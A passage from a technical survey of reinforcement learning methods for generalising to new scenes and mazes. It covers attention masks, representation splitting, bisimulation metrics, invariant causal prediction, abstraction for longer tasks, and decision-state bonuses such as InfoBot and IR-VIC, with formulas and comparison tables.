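Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point a camera at a red circle on a monitor, then tested it with videos playing on the screen. Towards the end of an episode, MaDi received a reward of 1.95 per step in training and 0.74 in the test, compared with 1.18 and 0.47 for SVEA. The mask therefore improved performance in both settings, but it did not reduce the share of reward lost when the videos appeared, which was about 60 per cent for each method.

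### Modelling the background separately

A mask discards the background. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, propose a method called SMG (Separated Models for Generalization) that models the background instead, so that the part of the network that chooses actions doesn't have to represent it. One encoder and decoder produce a foreground image $o^+$ and a mask *M*, and another pair produces a background image $o^-$. Together they must reconstruct the original:

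$$o'=o^+\odot M+o^-\odot(1-M)$$

Either branch could satisfy this by copying the whole image, so SMG adds other losses. One keeps the mask to a set share of the image, between 4 and 12 per cent depending on the task. For another, SMG replaces everything outside the mask with a random picture and trains the background branch to reproduce that picture. A third trains the network to predict which action the agent took between two successive steps from their foreground representations, which favours the parts of the image that the agent controls.

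SMG can also use its mask to make better augmented images. Overlay blends a photograph into the whole image, including the robot, whereas SMG can keep the robot intact and change only the background, which is almost exactly what the video tests do. Two final losses penalize differences in the critic's values and the predicted foreground between the original and augmented images.

On video hard, SMG averaged 749 over five tasks, compared with 590 for SGQN and 426 for SVEA in the same experiments. In the peg task, SMG scored 237 in training and between 219 and 237 in five test scenes, while SGQN averaged 66 across all six scenes. SMG's advantage was smaller when only colours changed, and SVEA slightly outscored it on two of the five colour hard tasks.

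Zhang and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and measured the average drop on video hard:

| Loss removed | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Same values in augmented images | 56% |
| Set size for the mask | 30% |
| Reconstruction of the replaced background | 23% |
| Prediction of the action | 22% |
| Same foreground in augmented images | 15% |

The most important loss makes the critic's estimates stable under augmentation, much as SVEA does, but does not itself identify what is relevant to the task. Some of the augmented images depend on the mask, however, so the contributions of the loss and the mask overlap. Without the limit on its size, the mask let almost the whole image through, so the augmentation replaced very little of the background.

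### Splitting the representation

A mask can show where the robot is, but the robot's own colour still gets through. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, address this by dividing the encoder's output instead of the image. Their method, T2RD, splits 200 numbers into 100 for content (μ) and 100 for style (ε), and only the content goes to the actor and critic. With a prime marking values from an augmented image, the three losses are

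$$L_{\text{consis}}=\lVert \mu'_t-\mu_t\rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{recon}}=\lVert d(\mu'_t,\epsilon_t)-z_t\rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{dyn}}=\lVert P(\mu'_t,a_t)-\mu_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The first loss keeps the content the same when the image's appearance changes. The second requires a decoder *d* to rebuild the original image's full representation *z* from the augmented image's content and the original's style. If any of the photograph's appearance leaks into the content, the reconstruction gets worse. These two losses separate content from style, but the content can still include irrelevant details such as the robot's shadow. The third requires a network *P* to predict the next step's content from the current content and the action, which is meant to favour features that matter for control. This brings T2RD close to methods that compare states by their behaviour rather than their appearance.

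Of the ten methods compared, T2RD scored best in 9 of 15 tests. Its advantage over SGQN was clearest with new colours, where it averaged 924 to SGQN's 845. On video hard it averaged 703, below SGQN's 748, mainly because it did much worse in walker-walk and ball-in-cup.

The loss meant to select task-relevant content made only a modest difference in the peg task. Without it, the average score over four test scenes fell from about 157 to 146, and individual scores varied widely between runs. On video hard, predicting the next step of the original image rather than the augmented one mattered more. When Wang and colleagues removed this prediction across the two versions, the finger-spin score fell from 833 to 609.

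### How much comes from the augmentation

T2RD trains on a mixture of random overlay and random convolution. Wang and colleagues also gave the mixture to other methods, which helps to separate its effect from that of the split representation. These are scores on video hard:

| Method | Augmentation | Finger spin | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | Overlay | 335 | 393 |
| SVEA | Both | 650 | 592 |
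| SGQN | Overlay | 822 | 544 |
| SGQN | Both | 746 | 596 |
| T2RD | Convolution | 227 | 213 |
| T2RD | Overlay | 464 | 519 |
| T2RD | Both | 833 | 725 |

Adding convolution to overlay raised T2RD's scores by 369 and 206 points. When both methods used this mixture, T2RD beat SVEA by 183 and 133 points. The choice of augmentation therefore made more difference than the split representation, although both helped. Augmentation also mattered more in MaDi, where overlay added 306 points without a mask and the mask then added 183. SGQN is an exception. With overlay alone, it beat SVEA by 487 points on finger spin, and the mixture made it worse.

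Identifying relevant features usually helps, but it is not a substitute for varied images. The images also have to vary in the right way. On finger spin, SODA scored higher on each test with the augmentation that resembled it. With new colours, it scored 892 using convolution and 793 using overlay. On video easy, it scored 363 using convolution and 695 using overlay.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. On finger spin with easy videos, SGQN scored 956 in Bertoin and colleagues' experiments and 592 in Grooten and colleagues'. The number of steps for which the agent repeats each action may explain the gap, since raising it from two to four lowered Bertoin and colleagues' score to 609.

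### Appearance changed, but the task did not

None of the benchmark tests of SGQN, MaDi, SMG or T2RD changed the task, the physics or the layout. MaDi also did well in a suite that moved the camera during an episode, but the robot and its goal stayed the same. Newer work still concentrates on appearance. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) trained an agent with a predictive model of its environment, and the agent outscored every method it was compared with on video hard. *VIGOR* (2026) tests such agents on 14 combinations of distraction and difficulty, covering colour, lighting, background and camera position.

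These results are therefore good evidence that learning where to look helps when the scenery changes, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps with new mazes or new rules. In Atari, agents using object masks handled those changes less well than new colours. Duckietown is the only case here with new layouts, and attention to the lane lines failed on some of the unfamiliar roads.

These methods can fail even when only appearance changes, if appearance carries information the task requires. Wang and colleagues note that T2RD might discard the texture of the ground as style, even when a robot needs it to choose a safe path. Zhang and colleagues expect SMG to struggle in a street full of pedestrians, where the relevant part of the image is neither small nor easy to outline.

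## Grouping states that call for the same behaviour

A mask can hide the background, but two images may also differ in the objects that matter and still require the same action. For example, a driver has to avoid an obstacle on the right whether it is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. State abstraction handles such cases by grouping situations by their consequences rather than their appearance.

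### When two states count as the same

A strict form of grouping is bisimulation. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ are bisimilar if, for every action *a* and every group *G* of equivalent states,

$$R(s_i,a)=R(s_j,a) \qquad\qquad P(G\mid s_i,a)=P(G\mid s_j,a)$$

Two states can be grouped only if each action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Corresponding states in door mazes that differ only in colour meet these conditions, because colour affects neither the rewards nor the moves.

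Two states can share a best action without being bisimilar. In a corridor with the goal at the left end, the agent should go left from every cell. But a cell one step from the goal and a cell five steps away are not bisimilar, because the agent reaches the reward after a different number of steps from each.

Exact equality is also brittle, since a tiny difference in reward puts two states in separate groups. A bisimulation metric therefore measures how far apart two states are:

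$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\lvert R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\rvert+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big]$$

The number *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the future gets. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of probabilities over states. It is the smallest possible total, when moving probability between states to turn one set into the other, of each amount moved multiplied by the distance it moves. If each action has only one possible outcome, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next states.

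Suppose there is only one action, *c* is 0.9, and the reward is 1 in state A and 0.5 in state B. If each state leads back to itself, the next states are as far apart as the current ones, so *d* = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9*d*, which gives *d* = 0.5. If both states lead to the same third state instead, the future term is zero and *d* = 0.05. A lasting difference in reward therefore counts ten times as much as one that lasts a single step. If the rewards were equal, *d* would be 0 in both cases, however different A and B looked.

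The distance also limits how much two states can differ in value. If *c* is at least as large as the discount factor, their best attainable returns differ by at most *d*/(1 − *c*). When both *c* and the discount factor are 0.9, the states that lead back to themselves are worth 10 and 5, so their difference equals the limit of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

### Training an encoder to match the metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It trains an encoder so that the distance between two representations, $z_i$ and $z_j$, matches the bisimulation distance between the observations they came from. For pairs of stored observations, the encoder minimises

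$$J=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

A second network, $\hat P$, predicts the next representation as a bell curve, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to calculate for such curves. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC compares only the actions the agent took, which makes the distance depend on the current policy. DBC builds on SAC and updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction network in turn.

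Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, an earlier method that learns by reconstructing the images, generally did best. With natural videos behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than SLAC and the other methods. But the videos also played during training, so this result measures learning amid distractions rather than transfer to a changed environment.

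Two further experiments did test transfer. In one, agents trained with coloured circles drifting behind the robot and then faced natural videos with no further training. Zhang and colleagues compared them with agents trained directly on the videos and concluded that DBC had learned to ignore the background. In the other, they trained an encoder with a reward for walking, froze it, and trained new policies on top of it for standing and running. This worked, as their theory predicts when the new reward depends only on things that also affected the old one. The encoder would probably fail for picking up objects, because objects did not affect the walking reward and it would have learned to ignore them.

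The theory also bounds the cost of merging states that are merely close. If an encoder matches the metric exactly and merges states within a distance ε,

$$\lvert V^*(s)-V^*(\phi(s))\rvert\le\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

where $V^*$ is the best attainable return and φ(*s*) is the group that contains *s*. With γ and *c* both at 0.9, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 2. If rewards are at most 1, the highest possible return is 10, so this is a loose guarantee even before adding the encoder's own errors.

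### How much the metric contributes

DBC combines the metric with other components, and any of them could be responsible for its results. One is self-prediction, which trains the encoder so that its current output and the action can be used to predict its next output, much as in T2RD. Another is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a representation to a standard average and spread.

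Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tried to separate these effects in 370 combinations of task and distraction. They compared five methods that learn a behavioural metric, including DBC, with plain SAC and DeepMDP, which do not. DeepMDP adds self-prediction and reward prediction to the agent. In some tasks, the agent received images with photographs, videos or random noise in the background. In others, it received measurements of the robot's body mixed with meaningless numbers.

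The study also measured directly how well an encoder ignores distractions. Let Pos be the average distance between representations of the same robot state with different distractions, and Neg the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\text{DF}=\frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}$$

If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores distractions completely scores 1.

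SimSR, one of the metric methods, did best in most tasks based on measurements, and another, RAP, did best in most image tasks. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven. On six measurement tasks chosen for closer study, layer normalisation changed the ranking. These are average scores out of 1,000:

| Method | Metric | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
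| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP did as well as SimSR, even though DeepMDP uses no metric. SimSR already normalises its representations in another way, which may be why adding layer normalisation made no difference to it. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance collapsed. DBC uses the same two prediction losses as DeepMDP and adds a metric, yet with layer normalisation it scored less than half as much as DeepMDP, so the metric probably lowered its score.

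Another experiment isolated the metric more strictly by training a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. A SAC agent collected the data, and the encoder had no influence on it. Encoders trained this way filtered out some of the distraction, but less than encoders trained only by self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. The experiment covered only the six measurement tasks, so a metric might still help with images, where RAP led.

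Luo and colleagues also tested transfer to new backgrounds in 14 image tasks. Every method struggled when the agent trained with one fixed photograph and was tested on another. When training and test both used greyscale videos, even plain SAC lost little performance on new videos. Earlier papers on behavioural metrics relied heavily on this greyscale test, which is a poor way to show that a metric is needed. Colour videos were considerably harder.

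A learned metric is likely to fall short of the theory. The exact bisimulation metric gives zero distance to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The policy-dependent version does not guarantee this, even if the policy is optimal, because a policy may act differently in response to the noise. Practical methods also use an imperfect prediction network and rewards collected under older policies.

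Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract and Explore*, warn that methods of this kind rely on frequent rewards and can become unstable or collapse without them. For example, if every stored reward is zero, the encoder can reduce DBC's loss to zero by giving all observations the same representation. A maze that gives a reward only at the goal comes close to this early in training, when the agent seldom reaches the goal. The metric then provides almost no information about keys and doors, where grouping states would be most useful.

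### Comparing several training environments

Data from one environment cannot show that something is irrelevant if it never changes there, however good the metric. Data from several environments can show this if the environments differ in the right ways. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) consider families of environments that share the same underlying states, rules and rewards but produce different observations, such as kitchens with different wallpaper for a robot that washes dishes. Lyle develops the work further in her thesis.

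The method builds on invariant causal prediction, a technique from statistics. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains the principle: given the direct causes of an outcome, the probabilities of that outcome stay the same when anything else in the system changes. One therefore looks for a set of variables $X_S$ that predicts the outcome *Y* in the same way in all training environments:

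$$P_e(Y\mid X_S)=P_{e'}(Y\mid X_S) \quad \text{for all training environments } e, e'$$

A cue that merely accompanied the reward in one environment will usually fail this test in another.

To find which variables an agent needs, the algorithm looks for the direct causes of the reward, then for the causes of those variables, and so on. It includes indirect causes because the agent must predict later rewards as well as the next one. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but later rewards also depend on how fast each is moving. Lyle proves that the full set of direct and indirect causes gives a valid abstraction in every environment of the family.

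This guarantee may not hold if a variable that does not affect the reward has the same value in all training environments. The method may then keep the variable, and the abstraction can fail when its value changes. Deliberately changing each such variable across the training environments is sufficient to avoid this. Two or three environments can therefore be enough, but 100,000 CoinRun levels were not, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

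In a small experiment, the observation had three variables, and the reward depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The third, $x_3$, was a noisy copy of the previous value of $x_2$, so it correlated with the reward without causing it. The algorithm trained on three environments with different noise and kept only $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear predictor that used only those two had no error when the experimenters set $x_3$ to new values, while the error of a predictor that used all three grew with the size of the change.

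This version assumes linear relationships and a list of separate variables. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, since 20 variables have about a million subsets. For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues trained an encoder instead. One network learns to identify which environment an observation came from using its representation, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The encoder must also keep enough information to predict rewards and, with the help of a separate encoder for each environment, the next image.

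When training included two background colours, a model built on this encoder predicted a simulated running robot's movements against new colours better than a model trained on the combined data without the extra losses. With only one training colour, the encoder seemed to keep information about the background. In another experiment, the camera angle varied instead, and the network was trained to imitate an expert. Its errors on a new angle grew during training, though more slowly than those of the alternatives.

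Only one experiment trained a full reinforcement learning agent. In a cart-and-pole task, the agent received the true measurements with some noise, along with noiseless copies multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The gap between its training and test performance was far smaller than for SAC trained on both environments together. Lyle reports that SAC failed even without noise in the true measurements, when it had no reason to prefer the copies. The result is encouraging, but the task had few inputs and the multiplier had already varied between the training environments.

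### Causal structure and new goal objects

These methods group states for one task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a description of the goal, which can change between episodes. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the goal object in the test differs from those in training. It learns a causal graph, a record of which variables affect which others at the next step. The graph is used to filter the state and is also given to the policy.

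They tested it with a simulated robot arm. In the lifting task, the block became a sphere. In the wiping task, the table had more friction, which is a change of rules rather than of goal. In the stacking task, both blocks changed shape and colour, and an immovable black block served as a distraction. The success rates were:

| Method | Lift a sphere | Wipe with more friction | Stack new blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
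| SAC | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| DBC | 61.2% | 51.7% | 42.8% |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |

State abstraction clearly helped, but in stacking, a wrong graph provided 23 of the 32 percentage points that abstraction added (fourth row). Much of that gain may therefore come from the structure of the network rather than from correct knowledge of causes. In wiping, however, the correct graph accounted for most of the gain.

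The goal objects were new, but the tasks were still lifting and stacking, so these tests don't show that the agent could pursue a different kind of goal. The method needs a state already divided into separate variables, such as the position of each block, and Wang and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

### From short tasks to longer ones

An abstraction might also help an agent trained on short tasks to solve longer ones. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies this case mathematically. The rules, rewards and observations stay the same, and only the starting states change. "Cross-scale" means that the agent starts near the goal in training and much farther away in the test, possibly in places it could not have visited during training.

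Their example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an endless grid and sees only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Its history of actions and observations can be arbitrarily long, so it cannot learn a separate response to every history. An abstraction φ assigns each history to one of a limited set of abstract states. Eight abstract states, each standing for a direction of movement, are enough for the agent to reach the goal in close to the shortest time.

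Bisimulation would separate too many histories. In the corridor, for example, it makes each distance from the goal a separate state. Mustakim and Lehnert relax this requirement by averaging the errors in predicted rewards and transitions, with more weight on situations the agent visits often. In a long corridor, all the cells outside the goal can then form one abstract state, because the prediction is badly wrong only next to the goal, where the agent spends little time. But the grouping depends on the policy. If an agent always walked away from the goal, the whole corridor could become a single state.

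Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the test and $\pi^\phi$ the policy that is optimal in the abstract version of the training task. With *J* for the expected return from the test starting states, the main theorem is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^\phi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\phi}\rVert+\frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\phi}\rVert+\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\rVert+\frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\rVert\Big]$$

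The sum covers the situations *d* that each of the two policies visits in the test, and the norms weight errors by how often the policy visits those situations. $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The terms marked φ measure what the grouping loses in rewards (*r*) and transitions (*p*). The terms marked OOD measure how much the abstract training task differs from the abstract test task, and more training on the original task cannot reduce them.

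The bound is loose when the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a transition error of 0.001 adds about 5 to the bound for each policy, and the highest possible return is 100. The bound is more useful for showing where losses come from than for predicting a score.

A corollary relates the loss to the number of abstract states, *n*. It assumes that the agent learns the abstract states it has visited to within an error ε after *T* steps and knows nothing about the rest. It also treats the frequencies of visits in training and test as random draws, with every possible pattern equally likely. The loss is then at most of the order of

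$$\frac{1}{n^{|A|}}+\frac{T}{T+n-1}\,\epsilon+\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}+B$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *B* covers real differences between the two abstract tasks. More abstract states make the grouping more accurate, so the leading term falls. But they also make it likelier that the agent will reach one it knows nothing about. With *T* = 100, the term for unfamiliar states is 0.09 for 11 abstract states and 0.5 for 101. Real training and test visits are seldom unrelated in this way, so the formula is better evidence of a trade-off than of the best number of states for a particular task.

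The hot-and-cold experiment showed the trade-off. Mustakim and Lehnert defined an abstract state as the agent's last few actions and observations, and varied how many it kept. They worked out the policy by listing all the recent histories possible from starts within three steps of the goal, then tested it from 50 steps away. The agent made the fewest mistakes when it remembered four steps. One or two steps contained too little information about direction. As its memory grew beyond four steps, the agent more often met histories missing from the list and had to act at random. It made more mistakes in total when it started farther from the goal, but not in proportion to the distance.

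In another task, the agent saw a sign at the start that pointed left or right towards the goal, and nothing informative afterwards. With an abstraction of three states, one for each sign and one for the goal, the agent performed perfectly from any distance. As the distance grew, a policy based on the full history soon became no better than random, because it had not been trained on histories that long. The three-state agent still had to start on both sides of the goal in training, or it would not have learned what one of the signs meant.

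In both tasks the researchers supplied the abstraction, and they leave learning one to future work. Limiting the number of abstract states is not enough on its own, because a smaller representation can still keep the wrong cue, as it did in the door maze.

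## InfoBot: a bonus for visiting decision points in new mazes

Most cells in a maze are in corridors, where the agent keeps walking regardless of where the goal is. It needs to know the goal's location only at junctions. An agent that could recognise junctions in an unfamiliar maze could head for them instead of searching every cell. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to detect these decision points in small mazes, then used the detector to guide exploration in larger ones.

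### Doorways and decision points

To find critical states in mazes, earlier researchers mostly looked for bottleneck states, such as doorways. They defined a bottleneck state either as one that lies on many different routes to a reward or as one that joins parts of the maze that have few other connections. Goyal and colleagues object that these definitions include too many states. In a T-shaped maze with the start at the bottom and a possible goal at each end of the top, every cell is a bottleneck, but the agent has to choose between routes only at the junction.

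Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, suggested measuring how much an agent needs to know about its goal in each state. Their measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For the action *A* and the goal *G*, given the state *S*, it is

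$$I(A;G\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,G)$$

where *H* is the entropy. If the agent takes the same action for every goal, learning the goal removes no uncertainty and the information is zero.

In a grid of six rooms where any room cell could be the goal, this quantity peaked in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, where routes to different doors crossed. It was often lower in the doorway itself, where only two moves are useful. The agent could get close to 90 per cent of the best performance with half as much goal information as the best policy used. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), Van Dijk and Polani later used the places where an agent needs new information about its goal as subgoals.

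### Charging the agent for using its goal

Goyal and colleagues turned the measure into a training objective for neural networks:

$$J=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\, I(A;G\mid S)$$

The agent earns reward but pays β for each unit of goal information in its actions. To calculate the cost state by state, they compare the agent's policy with a default policy, the average of its behaviour over all goals:

$$\pi_0(a\mid s)=\sum_g p(g)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

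The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,g)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

Averaged over goals and states, this divergence equals the mutual information above. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one to the left of a junction and one to the right:

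| Place | Action for left goal | Action for right goal | Default policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Forward | Forward | Forward | 0 bits |
| Junction | Left | Right | Left or right, 50% each | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit |

If β is 0.1 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, an agent that uses the goal at the junction gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that guesses gets 0.5 on average, so using the goal is better despite the penalty. In the corridor, using the goal would add a penalty without increasing the reward. Training therefore removes the agent's dependence on the goal wherever a habit is enough. Goyal and colleagues call the places where some dependence remains decision states.

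Averaging over every possible goal is often impractical, so InfoBot uses an approximation. An encoder turns the state and goal into a noisy list of numbers, *Z*, and a decoder chooses an action from *Z* and the state. Since the goal can influence the action only through *Z*, the action cannot carry more information about the goal than *Z* does. InfoBot also replaces the average of *Z* over goals with a fixed bell curve *q*, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives

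$$I(A;G\mid S)\le I(Z;G\mid S)\le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(Z\mid S,G)\,\|\,q(Z))\big]$$

The last step holds because the two sides differ by another KL divergence, between the true average of *Z* and *q*, which cannot be negative. In practice, then, the agent maximises the expected value of $r-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p(Z\mid s,g)\,\|\,q(Z))$. (The paper's formula for the training update adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake.)

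The approximation can overstate how much a decision depends on the goal. Suppose *Z* is a single number with a standard deviation of 1. If its mean at the junction is +2 for one goal and −2 for the other, the penalty is about 2.9 bits, although identifying one of two equally likely goals takes only 1 bit. If its mean in some corridor cell were +2 for both goals, the penalty would again be 2.9 bits, although *Z* would reveal nothing about the goal. Training discourages such unnecessary penalties in the mazes the agent practises in, but in an unfamiliar maze they could still cause ordinary cells to be mistaken for decision points.

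### Zero-shot tests in larger mazes

Goyal and colleagues first tested the trained policy without the bonus or further training in the test mazes. They used the MultiRoom task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds generated by a program. The agent walks through a chain of rooms to a goal in the last one. It sees only a 3-by-3 patch of its surroundings, but it receives its position relative to the goal. After training on two-room mazes, InfoBot solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while an ordinary agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, solved fewer than half.

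In another task, the agent starts in the middle of nine rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer ones. These are the success rates after training with small rooms:

| Agent | Medium rooms | Large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot without the information penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

Without the penalty, InfoBot's network did worse than A2C, so the network's design does not explain the gain. The penalty also seems to have helped in a maze modelled on Pac-Man, with dead ends and more branches. After training on a 6-by-6 maze of this kind, InfoBot reached the goal in 64 per cent of trials on an 11-by-11 version, compared with 47 per cent for a curiosity-driven agent and 8 per cent for PPO.

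The agents' behaviour helps explain these results. In MultiRoom they learned to follow the walls, and in the nine-room task they went straight from doorway to doorway. Both habits work for many goals and in larger mazes of the same kind.

However, the penalty would not stop an agent from relying on misleading visual cues, because it limits only the use of the goal, and the decoder still receives the whole observation. If the colour of a wall happened to show where the goal was in training, the penalty would even favour relying on the colour, because the agent would then need less goal information at the junction, and the junction would no longer count as a decision state.

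Other methods put the bottleneck on the observation instead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on the generalisation error that depends on how much information a representation keeps beyond what predicts the policy. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures learning speed rather than zero-shot success. Its agents trained on three random mazes and then learned a fourth, where those with a tight bottleneck approached the best reward about twice as fast as those without one.

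### Reusing the detector as a bonus

In the second stage, Goyal and colleagues froze the encoder, discarded the decoder and trained a new policy in the new mazes. Its reward was

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{c(s_t)}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid s_t,g_t)\,\|\,q(Z)\big)$$

where *c*(*s*) counts visits to a state. After 100 visits the bonus is a tenth of its original size, which keeps the agent from collecting it for ever. The term that was a cost in the first stage is now a reward. The agent had learned to use its goal sparingly, and now it earns a bonus for reaching places where the goal matters.

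Only the detector transfers here. The new policy has to learn in the test mazes, so the experiment measures help with learning and not zero-shot success. The detector came from two-room mazes, and the test mazes had three or five rooms of size 4, the smallest size used:

| Training method | Three rooms | Five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0% | 0% |
| VIME (bonus for learning how the environment works) | 54% | 0% |
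| Bonus for rarely visited states | 95% | 0% |
| Curiosity (bonus for prediction errors) | 95% | 54% |
| InfoBot | 90% | 85% |

The simpler bonuses did slightly better than InfoBot with three rooms, but InfoBot did much better with five. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to InfoBot having learned the structure of the task beforehand, which the other bonuses cannot do. They also reused a detector from the Atari game Seaquest in other Atari games, but compared it only with an agent that had no bonus, so they cannot tell whether recognising decision states was what helped.

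### IR-VIC and a stronger baseline

The five-room result did not hold up well when Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *IR-VIC*, repeated the comparison. They wrote their own version of InfoBot, since its code was not public, and trained every agent for about ten times as many steps. They also tested a harder case, with six rooms up to size 25:

| Bonus | Three small rooms | Five small rooms | Six large rooms |
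|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited states | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Untrained random encoder | 99.9% | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| Extra for corners and doorways | not tested | not tested | 85.9% |
| InfoBot | 99.9% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| IR-VIC | 99.3% | 99.4% | 92.9% |

In mazes with five small rooms, counting visits scored 0 per cent in the original experiment but 99.7 per cent in the later one, where even an untrained encoder beat InfoBot. Longer training probably explains the change, though the experiments may differ in other ways. InfoBot may still have learned faster early on, but its advantage in the original table did not last.

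Small rooms are also a poor test of whether a detector identifies the right places. A room of size 4 has an interior of 2 by 2 cells, so every cell is a corner. Modhe and colleagues note that in such rooms a bonus for corners and doorways is the same as a bonus for rarely visited states.

The large rooms are more informative. InfoBot led counting by 4.1 percentage points, but the standard errors of the two results were 1.2 and 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. IR-VIC's lead of 6.1 points is better supported but still modest. The extra bonus for corners and doorways did not improve results, which suggests that doorways are not enough to guide exploration. That bonus was only 5 per cent larger than the bonus for other cells, though this was the best of the sizes tried.

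IR-VIC finds its decision states without external goals or rewards. At the start of each practice episode, the agent draws an "option" Ω, a label with no meaning at first, and acts for 30 steps. Another network then guesses the option from the final state $S_f$. The agent maximises

$$I(\Omega;S_f)-\beta\sum_t I(\Omega;A_t\mid S_t)$$

where all the quantities are conditional on the starting state. The first term rewards the agent for making each option lead reliably to a different place. The second charges it for using the option on the way, just as InfoBot charges for using the goal. States where the option still influences the action become the subgoals, and the bonus in a new maze has the same form as InfoBot's.

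This detector needed only one practice layout, while InfoBot's needed several. But the network that guessed the option received the agent's exact coordinates there, and the results depended on β. The agent learned no useful options when β was 0.1, and the bonus helped less when β was below 0.01. Modhe and colleagues chose 0.01 by training on a separate set of large mazes, so the full procedure used rewards from mazes like those in the test. They also trained a new policy in the test mazes, as with InfoBot's bonus, so the success rates don't measure zero-shot transfer.

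### Rewarding actions that rarely work

Another approach looks at which actions have an effect. An agent can move forward almost anywhere, but it can pick up an object or open a door only in a few places. Seurin, Strub and colleagues, in *Don’t Do What Doesn’t Matter* (2021), reward an agent for making such actions work. Their method, DoWhaM, counts how often the agent has tried each action, *U*(*a*), and how often the action changed the state, *E*(*a*). The bonus is

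$$r_t^{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}\cdot\frac{\eta^{\,1-E(a_t)/U(a_t)}-1}{\eta-1}$$

if the state changed, and zero otherwise. *N* counts visits to the new state within the current episode, and a higher η favours rarely effective actions more strongly. With η = 10, an action that works once in 100 attempts has a bonus of 0.97 on the first visit, while one that works in 80 per cent of attempts has a bonus of 0.06.

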